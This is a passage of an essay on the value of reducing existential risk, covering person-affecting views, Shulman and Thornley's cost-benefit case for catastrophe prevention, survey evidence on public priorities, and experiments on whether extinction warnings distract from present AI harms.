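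A reader of the essay put the risk much higher. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and $1 billion of research cuts that to 9.9%, each life saved costs only $125. Someone who gives future generations no weight could therefore still put AI first. The two estimates differ because they assume different probabilities, not because of population ethics.

Person-affecting views differ in whom they count. Some include only people alive now, so a disaster in 2100 matters less than one tomorrow. Others also include anyone who will exist whatever we do, so a bomb with a timer set for 1,000 years would still count as a harm. The difference matters for lock-in, such as a permanent dictatorship. If later generations will exist under either a free or a tyrannical government, the dictatorship is bad for them on the broader view, even though on that view extinction does not harm the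 people it prevents from being born.

Almost any large event changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born, so the people living under the dictatorship in 200 years would not have existed without it. Defenders of the broader view have to compare how well each population lives instead of asking what happened to particular individuals. They also have to either count future happiness as well as future suffering or explain why only suffering counts. Someone who counts only future suffering might welcome a painless extinction, because it would prevent that suffering.

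Permanence can therefore matter to people who reject Bostrom's arithmetic, because they care how long people will suffer from a disaster. That reason does not apply to extinction, which leaves nobody to suffer.

### The case without the far future

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, far more than most definitions require. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 17 per cent over a century, or 1.85 per cent over a decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

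They propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. The measures include better laboratory safety, prototype vaccines, monitoring of sewage and waterways for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They judge that these would cut the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, that reduction would save more than 180,000 American lives in expectation.

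American agencies value saving a life by how much people will pay to reduce small risks of death. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7 per cent a year, the highest rate the government used.

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

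This is well above the cost, and about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The benefit is about 20 times the cost with the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3 per cent and a risk reduction of 0.5 points.

The 0.1-point reduction is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. If the true reduction were 0.05 points, the benefit on their cautious assumptions would be $323 billion, less than the cost. Thorstad and others also think Ord's estimates are far too high. If the chance of a catastrophe over the decade were 0.185 per cent, a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley calculate, the measures would have to remove more than half of it to reduce it by 0.1 points.

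Part of their case holds despite these doubts. They start from an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and calculate that cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1 to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year. Their pandemic measures would cost less, so the measures could pay for themselves even if a catastrophe that kills billions never happens.

Shulman and Thornley think that people who care about the far future should make this ordinary case to governments. A policy that treated the loss of the future as overwhelmingly bad could justify very high taxes and severe limits on technology for tiny reductions in risk, and they are right that voters would reject it. But caring about the future doesn't require such a policy. Someone can think it especially wrong for one generation to end humanity without believing that every sacrifice to prevent it is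 worth making.

Surveys suggest little support for giving extinction risk overriding priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63 per cent of an American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked it against seven other aims, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be 30 per cent for reducing the risk to deserve first place. In China the figures were 15 and 40 per cent.

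Coleman and colleagues then asked some people how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this lowered the probability they required for human extinction, from a median of 20 per cent to 9.5, but they gave preventing extinction no more priority over other issues than a control group did. People apparently don't set priorities by multiplying probabilities by stakes.

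### Where the choice of weight matters

Shulman and Thornley expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis and concern for the far future to support many of the same measures, including AI safety research and pandemic prevention. The two approaches differ more on nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5 per cent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at 0.1 per cent. Someone who counted only direct permanent losses would therefore move money from nuclear weapons to AI and pathogens, neglecting that a survivable war can make later disasters more likely.

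They also disagree about refuges, which are well-stocked shelters where people could survive a disaster and rebuild. A refuge would save only a tiny share of the people now alive, so it is a poor way to prevent present deaths, but it might lower *q* a great deal. Shulman and Thornley suggest letting citizens decide how much to spend on the far future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could put $1.65 billion a year into refuges.

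After governments have funded the best measures, further spending may achieve much less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research might halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection might halve the chance that an outbreak becomes existential. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but whichever one a government adopts second would cut it by only 0.25.

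The cost of reducing two dangers can change which one should come first. Suppose, in the worked ranking, that $1 billion would cut the chance of the pandemic by a tenth but the chance of the loss of control by only a hundredth. Spending it on the pandemic would save 5 million present lives in expectation, compared with about 750,000 for AI, but the AI spending would reduce the chance of permanent loss 18 times as much. AI becomes the better choice only if losing the future counts as at least 50 billion deaths, about six times the present population. Bostrom would spend the money on AI, while someone who expects birth rates to stay low would spend it on preventing the pandemic.

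The evidence also varies in quality. Public health agencies have centuries of data on epidemics, but nobody has ever observed a superhuman AI, so the 1 per cent chance of losing control to one could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. That uncertainty is no reason to ignore the danger, but it would be a mistake to treat *q* as known just because it looks precise.

Bostrom points out that when an analysis gives a very small probability, most of the danger may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. If a study puts a pandemic's *q* at 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the study is seriously wrong and the true figure is 10 per cent, the overall *q* is about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possible error. Research on how survivors would feed themselves or restart industry could therefore change priorities more than further argument about the value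 of future lives.

Someone unsure how much weight to give permanence can start with measures that reduce the risk of both recoverable and permanent catastrophes. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens could catch both a mild epidemic and one that might end civilisation. Keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, another of Shulman and Thornley's proposals, would make small and large wars less likely. A reader of *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* suggested that counting the smaller catastrophes prevented might raise the estimated value of such measures to people now alive about tenfold, because those catastrophes are so much more likely.

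### Whether existential warnings distract from present harms

Some critics worry that talk of human extinction distracts from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how large the effects would be.

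Reading about existential risk made people about a quarter of a point more inclined, on a five-point scale, to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which they still saw as more likely. In one experiment, people who had read headlines about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in a larger experiment three weeks later.

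Hoes and Gilardi provide good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. But they measured opinions after a single set of headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open how existential warnings affect political agendas, research funding and regulation. Public money and officials' time are limited even if worry isn't, so a ministry that assigns more of its AI specialists to bioweapons has fewer to work on biased hiring software.

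Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to win support for preventing it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises more when the messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.
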